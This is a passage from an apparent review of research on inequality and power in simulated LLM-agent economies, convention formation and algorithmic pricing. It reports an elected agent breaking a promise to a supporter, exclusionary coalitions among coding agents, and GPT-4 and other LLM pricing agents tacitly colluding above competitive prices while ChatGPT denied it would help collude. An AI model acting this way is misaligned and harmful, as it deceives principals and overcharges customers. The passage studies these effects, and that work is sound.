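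Each result comes from five runs per model and game, with the same model in every role. SovSim therefore cannot show what happens when a strong model rules weak ones, or the reverse. The agents also could not talk, punish a greedy leader or form alliances, which are the usual ways people protect a shared resource.

Agents can also ruin a shared resource without a leader. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in three of its five runs where all agents had equal status. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that four agents in identical roles overused a renewable energy reserve, to their own detriment. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents who shared a fishery could propose and vote on their own rules. Self-government raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but gave no advantage when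 there were too few fish to keep everyone alive.

### A town where extra money stopped at the businesses

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and talked to one another, and some owned businesses and could set their prices and wages. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks. The researchers recorded every payment, so they could trace how extra money moved through the town. The table compares runs with few and many tourists.

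| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists arriving per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue, in rupees | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales, out of 762 | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Wages paid, in rupees | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Wages as a share of revenue | 90% | 20% | – |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

The small rise in wages could easily be chance, so the businesses kept practically all the extra money. Yet the Gini coefficient among the agents was 0.67 with both few tourists and many, apparently because it didn't count money held in the businesses' own accounts. The measure likewise left out the platform in the first section that took a tenth from everyone.

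The records suggest that the owners did very little, although these figures make it look as if they used their power over workers. In a typical run of about 28,000 actions, agents changed a price only 18 times. Hardly any owners raised prices during a rush of tourists, as they would have if they were trying to profit from it. Regmi and colleagues had also designed the menus to change slowly, and nobody reminded the owners that they could raise wages. The researchers say their explanation would fail if such a reminder alone made wages respond to demand, but they did not test this.

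The simulation's rules may also have held workers back. About 97% of invitations to talk failed, mainly because the simulation limited how many conversations an agent could be in, so workers who wanted to ask for a raise together would have had trouble arranging a meeting.

In another set of runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each. Thirteen simulated days later, their gain relative to the other agents was still 96.7% of the gift. By two estimates, they spent 3% to 4% of it, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. A grant to poor agents in this town would therefore narrow the wealth gap for longer than a grant to people might, but it would bring other agents almost no business.

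### Why the wealth ranking hardly moved

Over two simulated weeks, the agents' starting and final wealth ranks had a correlation of 0.964. The ranking persisted mostly because wages were small relative to wealth. Wages came to about 2,600 rupees per agent, while median wealth was about 24,000. Few agents could have overtaken many others, however they behaved, and the ranking in a real town would also barely change in two weeks.

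The correlation fell to 0.832 in four twelve-week runs and to 0.752 in one 26-week run. By the end of the longest run, the Gini coefficient was 0.64 and the richest tenth of agents held 51% of the wealth, compared with 58% in the two-week runs. The town became slightly more equal over time, unlike the yard-sale model without redistribution. Regmi and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and five long runs are too few to show a general tendency.

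Changing the language model affected the results more than any other change to the agents. Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b shifted every measured outcome. The Gini coefficient rose by 5.8%, median wealth fell by 22.9%, and 62% more agents moved from one fifth of the wealth ranking to another. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, although a small effect could have been missed with only six matched pairs of runs. A high rank correlation in such a town therefore partly reflects the model, and a different model could produce a different distribution of wealth even if initial ownership stayed the same.

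### Elected leaders who control scarce work

*AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) tested what agents do with power over work that others need to stay in a simulated town. The town's owners rarely used that power. Six identical agents each started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 units a day plus a small amount for every call to their language model, and dropped out when they had none left. An agent that never worked would last less than 13 of the 25 days. Only three paid tasks, all cybersecurity puzzles, were available each day.

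The agents held elections in all twelve simulated worlds of the main comparison. In six, the winner decided who got the tasks, while in the other six the winner was a figurehead and the system assigned tasks at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality as the average of two Gini coefficients, one for tasks received so far and one for current energy. This average was 0.085 higher when the winner controlled the tasks. If control had made no difference, a gap at least this large would have arisen by chance about one time in forty.

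Leaders with real power gave themselves more work than figureheads got by chance. But they also left fewer days without anyone assigned, and the longest time an agent went without work fell from 5.7 days to 4.2. Concentrated authority thus made the economy run more smoothly while increasing inequality. The number of tasks per agent became only slightly more unequal, but the gap in energy grew much more. Agents who had run out of energy were counted as holding zero, so some of that growth may reflect which agents dropped out and when.

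Some candidates offered work for votes. One promised a supporter a task and the first choice of category, won the election, and gave that day's tasks to three others. It later admitted in a message that it had broken its promise. Agents also helped one another. Of 34 transfers to agents who could not pay the next day's charge, 32 were large enough to cover it.

The need to survive explains the gifts better than it explains the struggle for office. In four further worlds, running out of energy had no consequences. Transfers fell from 41 in the matched worlds to one, but agents still competed in elections and promised tasks to supporters. The longest spell without work grew by almost four days. The agents may have wanted control of the work for its own sake, or they may have followed patterns of electoral politics from their training text. All the agents started as equals, so the experiment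 shows that an office can create inequality among them, but it doesn't show that people who are already powerful would win the office.

Rules can also limit concentration. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) describes an agent economy in which four participants held 97.2% of the total at one point in October 2026. A few days later, the Gini coefficient was 0.745 for a raw count linked to the agents' activity and 0.582 for a measure moderated by taxes and refunds. The margins of error overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

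### Coding agents that share one machine

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that bargained only to get their own work done. Five coding agents each had to rebuild a different program before a deadline, but only one at a time could use the machine for running and testing code. They bid credits for time slots, exchanged private messages, and then voted on the order. Their instructions were to base the order mainly on the bids.

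Agents running newer, larger models added rules of their own. They took turns, repaid favours and built reputations. One justified keeping a burdensome promise by writing that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment." Agents running GLM-5.3 formed coalitions in 27% of rounds when they could remember earlier tasks, and never when they could not. Agents running three models also formed coalitions that shut out agents with similar needs, in 2% to 6% of rounds. Agents running the cheaper models did almost none of this and mostly relied on simple conventions, such as letting the shortest job go first.

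The researchers then gave one agent 1,500 credits per task instead of 1,000. Chance alone would put it first in about 20% of rounds.

| Richer agent's remaining budget | First place with GLM-5.3 | First place with GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| More than two thirds | 45% | 84% |
| Less than one third | 11% | 53% |
| All rounds | 34% | 73% |

The richer agent's initial advantage faded with GLM-5.3, which spent heavily at the start and then fell behind, but lasted with Luna, which bid more than its rivals throughout and seldom ran short. GLM-5.3 agents formed the most coalitions and Luna agents formed none, so alliances may have helped to limit the richer agent's advantage, but two models are too few to tell. Credits were replenished for each new task and winning brought no extra ones, which ruled out a feedback loop.

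Kumar and colleagues have not established whether these informal rules helped or harmed the group as a whole. They warn that advanced agents could form coalitions that cheaper agents cannot join, leaving people with cheaper agents worse off. Their experiments did not mix models, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, a private understanding between other people's agents could shut someone out of a resource even when that person offers the highest price.

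### Why these societies are weak evidence about human ones

Researchers sometimes use language-model agents as cheap stand-ins for people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested how closely twelve freely downloadable models match human behaviour in well-known experiments. In one, four players repeatedly choose how much to pay into a common fund. Eight of the eleven models with complete results paid in about as much as people do in the first round, but none did by the tenth. People's contributions usually decline over time, whereas seven of the models ended up paying in more than at the start. Inequality depends on how behaviour develops over many rounds, so knowing that a model matches people in the first round does little to help predict it.

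Some models also failed to respond to incentives. In one test, an agent could accept an offer or refuse it and receive 40 points instead. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. If a worker in a simulated town accepted low pay in the same way, an observer might conclude that the employer was powerful when the worker had not compared the alternatives.

A simulation can reproduce a group's overall behaviour without reproducing how individuals behave. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which people on a network chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. The best-matching of nine models reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off. However, on a regular grid, its agents differed from one another less than half as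 much as people did. Gaps in wealth come partly from differences in how people save, work and take risks, so a simulation whose agents vary too little could easily misstate those gaps.

Small changes in presentation can matter more than the incentives a study sets out to test. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of two options, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only the layout of an agent's description and found a difference of 76 points with GPT-5.2 but one point with another model. They argue that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it. Bin Tareaf concludes that current societies of this kind support exploratory claims at most. SovSim passed two such checks, the neutral role names and a change in how randomly the models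 chose their words, but Borah ran both on only two models.

These failures matter less for predicting how AI agents will behave in their own markets, because those agents need not resemble people. The sensitivity to presentation is then a finding in itself. If swapping two options can change what an agent does, a platform that decides how offers appear could influence many purchases without changing any prices.

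## Experiments on conventions and networks among agents

The agents in the simulated economies competed over money, energy or machine time. Researchers have also run experiments in which agents own nothing, to find out which conventions a group settles on and which agents the others choose to work with. Both can affect power, because a convention can favour one side, as the spoilage rule in the tomato market does, and an agent that many others listen to can influence what they do.

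### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play the naming game, a standard exercise for studying how conventions arise. In each round, the experimenters pick two agents at random and show both the same list of names, such as ten letters of the alphabet, in shuffled order. Each agent chooses a name without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent then learns what the other chose and adds the meeting to its memory, which holds its last five meetings.

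The agents don't know they belong to a group. They have a reason to match their current partner, but no reason to seek agreement across the whole group.

Suppose one agent says the name Q and its partner says M. Both lose points, and next time the first will probably try M. If it then meets another agent that says M, both gain points and keep using M. Once a name is slightly more common than the rest, agents that use it match more often and stick with it, while agents that fail to match tend to switch to it. With three of the four language models, whole groups agreed on one name within about 15 rounds, where a round is as many meetings as there are agents. Groups of 200 agents also agreed in about as many rounds.

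### A preference that no single agent has

All the names are equally good, so groups should settle on each one equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this with just two names, Q and M. They recorded which name agents chose with an empty memory, and then which name each of 40 separate groups settled on.

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
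| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the models had a statistically detectable preference at the start, yet groups running the three Llama models nearly always settled on M. The result for Claude is weaker, since chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about one time in twelve.

The researchers traced the cause in Llama 3.1. After a single meeting, its agents treated the two names alike, repeating a name that had worked and otherwise switching to their partner's. The difference appeared after two failures in a row, when an agent had tried both names without success. If its latest partner had said M, it chose M 85% of the time, but if its latest partner had said Q, it chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third meeting, about 56% of all choices were M. Agents saying M then matched their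 partners more often, which made M even more common.

Testing a single agent with no history would not reveal this preference, because it depends on how the model responds to particular sequences of successes and failures. Flint Ashery and colleagues found similar effects with random strings of characters and with differently worded instructions, so the effect is not specific to the letters Q and M.

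### When a minority can overturn a convention

The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one name and added agents that always said the other. They counted how many of these committed agents it took to make the whole group switch.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
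| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents, but it took a clear majority of committed agents to overturn M in Llama 2 groups. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. The figures for agents are rough because each comes from ten runs, or only three for Llama 3.

A company that ran a fifth of the agents in a market could try to act as a committed minority by ordering its agents never to deviate. With five committed agents among 24, 19 of every 23 meetings a committed agent has are with uncommitted agents. Before anyone switches, it loses an average of 24 points per meeting, while the uncommitted agents still gain about 67. Everyone gained 100 per meeting before the disruption and would again after the switch, so the committed agents would end up no better off than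 they started.

A real company would accept such losses only if the new convention favoured it, and a rich company could bear them for longer. But the other side would have more reason to resist if the convention cost them money, which might raise the threshold. Flint Ashery and colleagues left unequal payoffs to future research, so the experiment shows that a stubborn minority can change an arbitrary convention, but doesn't test whether it can impose an unfair one.

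Refusing to go along works in this game because it makes the majority lose points, which an objection alone does not do. In a swarm of agents at Google DeepMind, some agents objected when others broke the rules, but the objectors had no way to enforce the rules.

### How the size of the group changes the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words, most of them socially loaded, such as "man" and "woman". They used Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B from the Qwen family, and Llama 3.1 70B. The university's announcement, Quadir's *More different when AI agents work together study suggests*, gives the range of group sizes as two to a million.

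The researchers simulated the million agents rather than running them live. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five meetings can have only 1,365 different histories, so they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each history. They then drew the simulated agents' choices from those probabilities. In smaller groups, this method closely matched the behaviour of live models.

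Interaction sometimes amplified agents' existing preferences. Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" when they had no history, and groups of 24 chose it more often than that leaning alone would suggest. In other cases interaction created a preference. GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but they settled on "African" 60% of the time in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100, and practically always in groups of 1,000. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents and very small groups preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

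Larger groups are more predictable because luck matters less. One or two early matches can decide the outcome in a group of three, but in a group of 1,000 early accidents largely cancel out, and a slight asymmetry in how the model responds to its history decides the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Large Llama groups never agreed on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more".

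A company that tested its agents only in groups of five would therefore miss the Llama reversal. According to Quadir, Baronchelli, also this study's senior author, concludes that developers need to test a range of group sizes.

Agents in the naming game see only their own interactions, but in experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, agents saw a stream of other agents' choices. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, more capable models generally kept agreeing in larger groups, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did so with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* reports that the majority's influence stayed the same or grew slightly as groups went from 20 to 500 agents, while the influence of the agents' own preferences tended to weaken. In such settings, an option that starts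 with a majority has a good chance of keeping it, even if most agents would have chosen differently alone.

### A default that nobody chose

Flint and colleagues caution that the bias they measure is a mismatch, within the task, between what single agents prefer and what the group settles on. It is not a departure from human values, and they make no claim about which word a group should choose. They also removed nearly all context, and agents might have different preferences in a realistic conversation. When the researchers let agents add short justifications for their choices, groups still developed new preferences that grew stronger with group size, but it is uncertain whether reversals also occur under those conditions.

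The result has only limited relevance to power. Groups of Qwen or Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences. If thousands of agents exchanging job advertisements needed a standard pronoun for a manager whose name they didn't know, they could therefore settle on a socially loaded default that no company, user or single agent had chosen. That default could depend on which model was most common.

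The experiments give no sign that such defaults consistently favour groups that already have power. "Mexican", "African" and "gay" all won in the examples above. Winning a naming game also gives nobody money or authority. A default would affect power only if it changed how people or agents treated someone, for example by making an advertisement less attractive to women, and the naming game does not test that.

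### How a lead in connections grows

Agents also have to choose whom to deal with, and preferential attachment can preserve an early lead. The two sellers from the first section, who start with ten and two customers, attract new customers in proportion to those they already have. By the time there are 72 customers, on average the first seller's lead has grown from 8 to 48 customers, but its share of the market is the same.

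In a more general version, the probability of choosing a seller is proportional to *x*^β, where *x* is the number of customers it has and β measures how strongly popularity attracts new ones. When β is 2, the next customer chooses the larger seller 96% of the time, and that seller's share tends to grow towards the whole market. When β is 0.5, the next customer chooses the larger seller 69% of the time, and the smaller seller gradually catches up. Inequality can therefore persist, widen or shrink under preferential attachment, depending on β.

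Language models seem to favour popular partners. *Human nature also manifests in AI* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) reports that Papachristou and Yuan tested models for three habits people have when choosing contacts: preferring the well connected, befriending friends of friends, and preferring people like themselves. The models showed all three. In *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) showed agents the existing links in a network and asked them to add new ones. Over more than a million decisions, agents favoured participants that already had many links.

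Following the crowd can be sensible if popularity reflects quality, but if popularity reflects an early start, a better newcomer may struggle to attract partners.

### Which agents end up at the centre

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) studied these effects in networks that each contained two types of agent. Each agent held only part of the information needed to answer a question. One agent wrote a paragraph to persuade another to work with it, and the recipient decided whether to accept and how much text, discussion and reasoning effort to allow. The abstract gives the number of agents as 100, but the listed settings would produce about 54, because each network started with four agents and gained one in about half of its 100 steps.

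The researchers measured a type's influence as the amount of communication it sent divided by the amount it received. When the two types differed only in their model, the stronger model usually had more influence. This was true of GPT-4.1 compared with GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 3.1 8B. Closed models also generally had more influence than freely downloadable ones.

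An agent's assigned role could affect its influence more than the strength of its model did. When all agents ran the same model, "Explainers" gained more influence than "Verifiers", and "Proponents" in a debate gained more than "Opponents". Zhang and Krishnamurthy then gave the favoured roles a weaker Gemini model and the other roles a stronger one, and the weaker agents still usually gained more influence. The researchers call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the invisible barriers that keep qualified people out of top positions.

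The comparison with a glass ceiling is only partly convincing. A verifier receives and checks other agents' answers, so it can be expected to receive more than it sends. Its low score may reflect this division of labour rather than exclusion. Weaker models kept their influence in a favoured role, which is more relevant to power because it suggests that whoever assigns the roles can decide which agents influence the others.

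To test the effect on accuracy, the researchers kept the finished networks unchanged and let the agents exchange information for five more rounds, using 50 questions. Correct answers became more common from round to round when reliable agents were central, while false statements spread when less reliable agents were central. Reducing how much the favoured agents could send modestly improved truthfulness when those agents were unreliable, and lowered it when they were reliable. All agents in these tests ran Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results do not compare strong models with weak ones.

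### What the experiment's rules build in

Part of the preferential attachment is built into the experiment, because a program, rather than the agents, selected who would approach whom, and it selected a type more often the more that type had already communicated. Suppose that after 20 steps a network has 14 agents, seven of each type, and one type has sent 70% of all communication. Under the paper's settings, the program then picks that type as the sender in about 65% of new approaches between existing agents, before any agent has expressed a preference.

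The rule doesn't explain why the same type usually won. If recipients had judged all pitches alike, either type could have pulled ahead by luck, and its lead would gradually have faded. So the direction of the gap is evidence about the agents' choices, though its size also reflects the rule. Zhang and Krishnamurthy justify the rule by pointing out that real agents cannot see a whole network either. A platform that lists popular sellers first would have a similar effect.

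Within the chosen type, the program picked an agent at random. The experiment can therefore show an advantage for a type, such as one company's model, but it provides little evidence about whether a single popular agent would gain a growing lead over others of its type. Recipients also saw the name of the sender's model, so they may have chosen senders with familiar or newer model names over senders with better pitches. If agents in real markets also favored familiar names, established AI companies would have an advantage over newcomers with equally good models.

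### Elites among identical agents

Unequal influence can also arise when all agents run the same model. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) gave groups of 8 to 512 identical agents coding, planning and reasoning tasks, and tracked who contributed to each line of work. Agents could split a task, revise or contradict an earlier claim, or merge several claims. Claims that had already attracted activity tended to attract more, and the agents behind them stayed involved.

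In the largest groups, the busiest tenth of active agents did up to 34% of the work, 24 percentage points more than an equal split would give them. Concentration was also higher where popular claims attracted new work more strongly. The agents had the same model, instructions and tools, so differences in skill cannot explain the gap, but some of it would arise by chance. If 512 agents contributed at random, ten times each on average, the busiest tenth would do about 16% of the work. Some network designs, such as the star, also put certain agents at the centre from the start.

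Venkatesh and Cui call the busiest agents "intellectual elites", but they measured shares of work, not wealth or authority. A busy agent may have great influence over the final answer, or it may just keep revising a disputed claim. Large groups were much better at producing new lines of work than at combining them. When the researchers made agents merge competing claims once too many had piled up, the elite's share of the work fell and success rates rose by 2% to 12%.

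### Links between similar agents

The third habit that Papachristou and Yuan tested was homophily, the preference for partners like oneself. In *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) studied it among more than 70,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network for AI agents. The agents tended to follow others that presented their gender in a similar way. Hilbert's *Multi-AI-Agent Social Networks* discusses related experiments in which agents also formed links based on similarities in gender and education.

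Homophily can preserve inequality even if nobody treats outsiders badly. Suppose graduates' agents mostly exchange job leads with one another, and graduates hear about better jobs to begin with. The best leads then circulate among people who already have good jobs. Homophily could also protect a disadvantaged group, because its agents would meet fewer opponents that expect them to accept a smaller share, as in the bargaining models with tagged groups.

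Neither effect is certain to appear in real markets. Agents on a social network present personalities, but an agent that buys vegetables may reveal nothing about the gender or education of the person it represents.

### Why separate agents may act alike

In most of these experiments, all the agents in a group ran the same model. Agents in a real market come from several companies, but they may still share biases. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found that different companies' models often give very similar answers, even to open-ended requests. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers described it as either a river or a weaver. Likely reasons for the similarity include overlapping training texts, similar methods of refining models, and training on other models' output.

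Agents that serve rival principals could therefore make the same choice without communicating. A restaurant owner who switched to another provider to escape the spoilage rule might find that the new agent accepted it just as readily. Because many of these agents would start with the same expectation, they could also form a convention faster than independent agents would.

However, models that answer a question similarly can still behave differently in a group. The four models in the study by Flint and colleagues started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but after interacting, two favoured one word and two favoured the other. The researchers did not mix models within a group, so it remains open whether a mixed population would follow its most common model, settle on a compromise or fail to agree.

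## Pricing, trading and hiring systems already in use

Companies have for years used software to set prices, trade shares and sort job applications, with money and jobs at stake. When sellers' software settles on a price much as groups of agents in the naming game settled on a name that nobody had proposed, customers pay for the result, whereas nobody lost money in the game. Much of the software companies use is far simpler than today's AI agents, and its record is a better guide to them in some fields than in others.

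### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If both charge a high price, each earns $100 a day, and if both charge a low one, each earns $60. If only one charges the low price, it earns $150 and its rival $40. On any single day, each station earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other charges.

Now suppose that after either station cuts its price, both charge the low price for the next two days and then return to the high price. The station that cuts earns $150 on the first day and $60 on each of the next two, for a total of $270, compared with $300 if it had kept the high price. So neither station cuts, and drivers keep paying a supracompetitive price, meaning one above the level competition would produce. Economists call this tacit collusion, because the owners never have to speak to each other. Competition law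 usually targets explicit agreements, so it often cannot address tacit collusion.

The threat works only if the rival responds quickly. If the rival took three days to notice, the station that cut its price would earn $570 over five days instead of $500. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes leaves almost no time to profit from a cut.

### What simple pricing programs learn

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs could discover this strategy by themselves. Two simulated sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a score for every action in every situation. Here the actions were 15 possible prices, and a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period. That made 225 situations, so each program kept 3,375 scores. After each period, it updated one score using the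 profit it had just made and an estimate of future profit. It picked prices at random at first, then increasingly picked the one with the highest score. The programs could not communicate, had no information about the market and had no instructions to collude.

The two pricing programs' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why neither program cut its price, the researchers forced one of them to do so for a single period. The competitive price in this market was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92, and in the most common case both programs had been charging 1.78. The other program then cut its price by 13%, to about 1.54. Prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods, and the program that had cut first lost 3% to 4% of its long-run profit. When the researchers removed the programs' memory or made them give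 little weight to future profits, most of the extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that the threat of retaliation kept prices high.

When one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, both earned more than they would have under competition, but the high-cost seller gained more in proportion. Its profit grew by a factor 1.44 times as large as the low-cost seller's. Tacit collusion can therefore protect an inefficient company from a better rival that would otherwise take its customers. The effect was weaker with more sellers, but four programs still raised profits 56% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When a competitor entered and left at random, the gain fell to under 60% on the same measure.

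With typical settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods to finish learning, or about eight years if they change prices every five minutes. Companies could train their programs in a simulation first, but what a program learned with one opponent was of limited use against another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. The programs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the time they had originally taken to learn.

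The result also depends on the market and the program. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper one gets every customer. The study paired seven common learning methods in every combination. Of the 21 markets without one method that tended to keep prices high, 20 ended near the competitive price. Other critics argue that some programs charge high prices only because they have not tried enough low ones. Customers pay the same whether or not this mistake causes the high price, but if it does, the price would fall once a seller bought a better program.

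### Language-model agents need no long training

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested agents running GPT-4 in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The agents reliably reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, so the objection about learning time no longer holds for these agents.

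Small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices. One version repeated that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability. The other encouraged riskier experiments and noted that charging less than the competitor usually means more sales. Prices averaged about 1.69 with the second version. They were much higher with the first, and profits came close to those of a monopoly. When the two sellers used different versions, the one using the second charged less and earned more.

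The agents' notes suggested a concern about price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's prices by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, while a sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about the same amount.

A company would find it hard to prevent this by wording its prompt carefully. When the researchers added that earlier profits were preferable to later ones, the average price stayed at about 1.69, although in theory sellers who value immediate profit should cut prices more readily. The agents' plans also mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Asking the model directly could mislead a company too. In October 2024, ChatGPT answered the researchers that it would not help anyone collude with other sellers,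 although agents running a related model had kept prices high.

When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a more capable model, the average price was still 22% above the competitive level, at 1.79. How a company sets up its agent may matter as much as the model. In the market for identical goods, Bichler and colleagues found that agents could sustain high prices if they chose a new price every period and saw the full record of their rival's prices. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing every 25 periods moved towards competitive prices.

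### When sellers use different agents

Real competitors rarely use identical software. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, mostly using versions of DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents, but not "short-sighted" ones, to consider profits over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
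| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals or information weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Five sellers were enough to bring prices close to the competitive level, so the risk of collusion seems greatest in markets with few sellers, where companies already have the most power over customers.

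The number of sellers that can sustain high prices also depends on the model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested the cheapest models from four companies in markets where all four sellers ran the same model. Sellers gained 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly with Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% with DeepSeek's model. Sellers running GPT-5 nano gained nothing, because their prices drifted so high that they lost too many customers.

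Lee then put agents running different models in the same markets. Markets that included Gemini agents tended to have higher prices, because those agents started high and stayed there. But the Gemini agents earned less than their Claude and DeepSeek competitors, which charged a few cents less and took more of the sales. After prices had settled, the Gemini agents responded to only about one in five new undercuts. The seller that pushes prices up therefore does not necessarily gain a larger share, and a regulator that punished only the price leader could miss the sellers that profited most.

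Researchers disagree about whether an instruction not to collude helps. Keppo and colleagues found that agents running GPT-5-mini responded to one. In the *Institutional AI* (2026) experiment, a rule in the instructions did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. The same paper cites research in which a platform and its sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. Giving customers their own agents may therefore not protect them if platforms and sellers learn how those agents choose.

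### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Without a list of the stations that bought it, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) identifies likely adopters by abrupt changes in how they set prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became available. Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, for example because they expect business to improve. To reduce this problem, the paper uses adoption across a station's parent brand, which depends less on conditions at any one station.

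Assad and colleagues reported in a 2020 version of the study that adopting pricing software raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors. Where there were exactly two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. If the software had simply predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The pattern fits programs that have learned not to undercut each other, although prices alone cannot prove what the programs learned.

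A station that adopted the pricing software alone gained no measurable advantage over its neighbour, so the software shifted money from drivers to station owners rather than from one station to another. Other research that Lee reviews suggests that even adoption by a single seller can raise prices in some markets. If one online shop can update its prices faster than its rivals, the rivals have less reason to undercut it, and all of them may end up charging more.

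The German result probably applies to language-model agents in markets with two or three local sellers, since those agents reach high prices sooner and without special training. It applies less well to large online markets. Even five agents struggled to keep prices high in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, and new sellers can enter online markets more easily than local ones.

### Rent-setting software

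RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents for available apartments every day. Unlike the two petrol stations, competing landlords used the same program. It drew on confidential data from many of them, so its recommendations could reflect the rents neighbours actually charged, not just those they advertised. The White House (2024) estimated that landlords used a RealPage algorithm to price nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings.

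Estimates of what this cost tenants differ widely. The White House analysis put the cost at $70 a month per apartment in buildings that used such software, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to a summary by the housing campaign group NLIHC, *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs of Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, estimate $25 a month across 4.2 million apartments, or about $1.3 billion a year. Their rent and vacancy data run from 2005 to 2019, so they do not cover the recent years in the White House estimate.

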